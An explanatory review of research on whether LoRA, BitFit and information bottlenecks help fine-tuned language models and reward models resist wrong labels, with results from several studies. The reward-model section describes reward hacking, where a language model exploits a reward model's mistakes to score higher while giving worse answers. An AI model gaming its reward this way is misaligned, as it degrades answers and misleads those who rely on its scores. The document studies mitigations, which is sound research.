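Fine-tuning takes a model trained on a large body of text and adjusts it with a much smaller set of examples, some of which may have wrong labels. A developer can limit how far these examples change the model instead of making the model smaller. The usual way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

### A small update to a large model

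LoRA freezes a weight matrix with k inputs and d outputs and adds a rank-r update BA, where B is d by r and A is r by k. In Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model, many matrices have d = k = 4,096, so a rank-16 update has less than 1% as many numbers as the full matrix. The update depends on only 16 features of the layer's input and can change the output in only 16 directions. This constraint applies only to what fine-tuning adds, and the model keeps whatever it memorised in pre-training.

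In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They trained Llama-2-7B on 110,000 programming exercises. After four passes through the data, the rank-16 LoRA model solved 35.8% of the test problems and the rank-256 model 49.8%. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight passes. But LoRA preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. On questions about science and common sense, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and a rank-64 LoRA model 50.9%. Weight decay and dropout, at the strengths tested, did not protect these abilities.

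This paper's comparisons measure forgetting, not the effect of errors in the training data, though later work has cited it as evidence that LoRA resists wrong labels. The forgetting result also depends on the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the rate that worked best for learning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried many rates in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, a small older language model, they found a fully fine-tuned version that learned at least as much and forgot less, as long as fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training. They found a similar result for Llama-2-7B on mathematics. A low learning rate also limits the update, so some of LoRA's protection may come from changing the model less, whatever the rank of the update.

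### How many labels an adapter can memorise

In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Steele (2026) argues that the trained update, called an adapter, has too little capacity to memorise many wrong labels. B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, but r² of them are redundant, because multiplying B by an invertible r by r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. The update therefore has r(d + k − r) free numbers. Each training example imposes at least one condition on it, so when the number of examples n exceeds r(d + k − r), the update cannot fit some sets of labels.

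For a single Llama-2-7B matrix at rank 16, the limit is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 16) = 130,816 examples. The 110,000 programming exercises fall below it, while a popular set of 395,000 mathematics questions is about three times the limit. But developers usually adapt all seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which gives about 40 million free parameters. That is about a hundred times the number of mathematics questions, so they do not reach the limit if each question counts once. They could reach it if the model had to memorise long random answers token by token, since the 395,000 examples contain about 103 million tokens.

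The theorem guarantees only that some set of labels is unreachable, which need not be the noisy set in the training data. Fitting a class label is also easier than matching an exact output, because the model only has to give the labelled class the highest score. Steele acknowledges both points and treats the bound as a qualitative guide for classification. Counting parameters can mislead even more in other models. For example, a sine curve with one parameter can fit any labels.

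Steele's own experiments come closer to the limit. They adapt two matrices in each of the six layers of DistilBERT, a small language model with 768-wide matrices, which gives about 74,000 trainable parameters at rank 4 and 292,000 at rank 16. The dataset, AG News, has 120,000 training examples of news stories in four topics. After 50 passes through the data, adapters of rank 2 and 4 had not fitted all the noisy labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 nearly had, even with 40% of the labels wrong. Rank can therefore limit memorisation when the model is small and the dataset large.

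### Choosing the rank and finding the errors

A very low rank also prevents the model from learning the task. Steele estimates the error on new examples, up to constant factors, as

r^(−2α) + (1 + η) rd/n,

where η is the share of wrong labels and α measures how well a low-rank update can represent the task. The left-hand term is what the update is too small to learn, and the other is the error from fitting a limited and noisy sample. The best rank is proportional to

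(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)).

Steele concludes that the best rank is lower when the data are noisier, but the formula implies only a small change. Going from no wrong labels to 40% lowers the best rank by 11% if α is 1 and by 7% if α is 2, and Steele calls values of α in this range common. A best rank of 8 would fall to about 7. In tests on AG News with 30% wrong labels, the best rank was about 8.

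Another theorem concerns timing. Correctly labelled examples push the weights in shared directions, while random errors push them in scattered ones, so the shared pattern grows faster. Under simplifying assumptions, the network starts to fit the errors after a time proportional to

log(1/η) / σ_r,

where σ_r is the strength of the weakest of the r clean directions. With 40% wrong labels this happens 43% sooner than with 20%. In the experiment on AG News, adapters learned the correct labels first, and those with higher rank began to memorise errors earlier. Steele presents the effect of rank as a confirmation, but the formula implies the opposite, because raising r adds weaker directions and so lowers σ_r.

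To find wrong labels, Steele's RACT method trains one adapter of rank 4 and another of rank 16 on the same frozen model. It flags a label as wrong if the larger adapter fits it much better than the smaller one does, and it can then retrain on the remaining examples. The table shows results with 30% of labels flipped at random.

| Dataset | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, RACT |
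|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.6% | 77.4% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.5% | 59.5% | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| AG News | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 79.5% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 86.5% |

RACT found most of the errors but barely changed accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on film reviews. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a three-layer network that was wrong more than half the time, so its result is weak evidence about image classification. Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so the evidence that LoRA is more robust has to come from other researchers' tests. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* also uses two adapters to detect errors, but it trains one to memorise the clean examples and the other to memorise the noisy ones.

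### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same wrong labels

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) made the direct comparison in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, using BERT, an older language model. The tasks included sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment (SST-5) and bank customers' messages into 77 types of request (BANKING77). The table gives each method's peak accuracy on clean test data and its average over the last few training passes.

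| Task and wrong labels | Full, peak | LoRA, peak | Full, late | LoRA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% symmetric | 51.3% | 52.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | 47.9% | 48.2% | 35.5% | 46.1% |
| SST-5, 60% dependent on the text | 44.8% | 44.2% | 38.9% | 39.8% |
| BANKING77, 20% symmetric | 88.8% | 89.2% | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | 78.2% | 81.9% | 58.5% | 77.5% |
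| BANKING77, 40% asymmetric | 66.9% | 64.5% | 54.6% | 61.8% |

LoRA's advantage appears mainly late in training, where it reaches 19 points. At their peaks the two methods are usually within a point of each other, and full fine-tuning is ahead in two of the six rows. Someone who could stop training at the right moment would gain much less from LoRA. The advantage also shrinks when the errors depend on the text, which is closer to how people make mistakes.

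BitFit limits the update in a different way, by training only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its outputs), and had a similar effect. With 60% symmetric noise on BANKING77, it peaked at 80.1% and averaged 76.5% late in training.

Kim and colleagues also found that LoRA fitted the correctly labelled examples less well when wrong labels were present. Their method, CleaR, uses the loss to estimate how likely each label is to be correct, and has doubtful examples bypass the adapter more often at each layer. On BANKING77 with 60% symmetric noise, it raised LoRA's accuracy late in training from 77.5% to 83.5%. The gain came from controlling which examples could change the adapter, without making the adapter smaller.

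A more recent test found no benefit from LoRA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 restaurant and business reviews, each labelled positive or negative. GPT-2 scored 91.3% after full fine-tuning on clean labels. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, choosing examples for their influence on the model, full fine-tuning scored 75.5% and LoRA 73.9%. They trained Llama-2-7B only with a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. With 40% of the labels flipped, three runs that differed only in the random seed scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%.

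The Llama adapter was large enough to memorize which labels were wrong, so limited capacity cannot explain the good run. The adapter had rank 32 in all seven matrices of every layer, or about 80 million trainable parameters, and recording which of 10,000 two-way labels are wrong takes only about 9,700 bits. With two classes, a 40% rate of wrong labels is also close to the point where they become the majority, so small differences in training can matter a lot.

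The same study damaged the review texts instead of the labels, adding typing errors or grammatical mistakes to as many as 40% of the training examples. For all three models, accuracy on clean reviews stayed within half a point of the result from training on clean data. GPT-2 had no constraint on its update, so the models' resistance to this damage did not come from low rank.

LoRA rank affects how much text a model stores verbatim. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on data that included medical records. When each record appeared ten times, the model memorised almost none at rank 4 and nearly half at rank 1,024. The highest rank was not the most accurate, so some of the extra capacity went to memorisation that did not help the task. However, these records were genuine text, and a model may memorise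 a repeated record more readily than a one-off error.

None of these comparisons used labels written by a weaker model, which are cheaper than human labels. A weaker model tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs, and an adapter can learn the pattern in those mistakes. Tests with randomly flipped labels probably overstate how well LoRA would resist such errors.

### Bottlenecks in reward models

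Many language models also learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then trains to earn high scores. If the reward model has learned the wrong things from the comparisons, the language model can exploit those mistakes and score higher while giving worse answers.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, inserted a variational bottleneck into the reward model, between the part that reads an answer and the part that scores it. Training maximises

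I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of answers, S their representation and Y the record of which answer people preferred. The penalty applies to what the representation holds about the answers beyond the preference.

The experiment replaced the human judges with a fixed model of 7 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. Reward models of 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights were then trained on its comparisons, with 25% of them reversed. When a language model trained against a standard reward model, its true score eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and the reversed comparisons made this worse. With the bottleneck, both scores kept rising whether or not comparisons were reversed. The bottleneck helped at all three sizes, and even with it, larger reward models did better than smaller ones.

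The objective does not explain the resistance to reversed comparisons, because I(X; S | Y) does not penalize an encoder for storing every given preference, right or wrong. The ordinary bottleneck likewise does not penalize an image encoder for storing every label. The random noise in the representation may make such storage difficult, and the bottleneck may help mostly by discarding irrelevant features of the answers. The improvement when no comparisons are reversed fits the second explanation.

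A common alternative limits the language model instead, by penalising it for moving away from its original output probabilities. In the simulation with 25% reversals, a weak penalty helped and a strong one reduced the true score, but the bottleneck did better than the penalty at every strength tested. The results were less uniform on real human preferences. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, had GPT-4 compare answers from models trained with the bottleneck against those from models trained with a standard reward model and the penalty. The table shows how often the bottleneck won and lost, with ties making up the rest.

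| Language model | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64.4% | 9.9% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1% | 12.1% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

The bottleneck won clearly on helpfulness but lost narrowly on harmlessness for two of the four models. The researchers then penalized answers whose compressed representations were far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. For Llama-2-7B, this widened the bottleneck's lead on harmlessness to 42.8% against 16.1%. Nobody knows how many of the human preferences were mistaken, so these results do not measure resistance to wrong labels.

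Tests that do add errors usually do so at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs as the standard protocol. Human judges also share habits, such as favouring longer answers. These habits help predict their choices, so the I(S; Y) term encourages the reward model to keep them.

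### Compression in pre-training

There is less evidence on pre-training, and most of it concerns compression that arises without being imposed. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information a model's representations hold about the preceding text and about the text that follows. In a model with 7 billion weights, both quantities rose early in pre-training. The model then slowly lost information about the preceding text, approaching the limit at which it keeps only what helps prediction. Smaller models compressed little. Across six families of models, those closer to the limit did better on six benchmarks.

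Conklin and colleagues measured compression in ordinary training, so their results do not show that adding a constraint would help. The correlation with benchmark scores does not concern corrupted text. A representation close to the compression limit can still reproduce a consistent falsehood, because the falsehood helps predict the text that contains it. The pre-training experiments with planted documents, false arithmetic and random tokens varied the size of the model or the kind of error, but did not impose a constraint such as a bottleneck or a low-rank update.

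Limiting the update can also reduce performance when there is a lot to learn. Biderman and colleagues continued pre-training Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. The best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4% of the programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning, and 20.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 29.3%. In the programming runs, the changes made by full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings. They note that a low-rank solution might still exist, but training may not find it.
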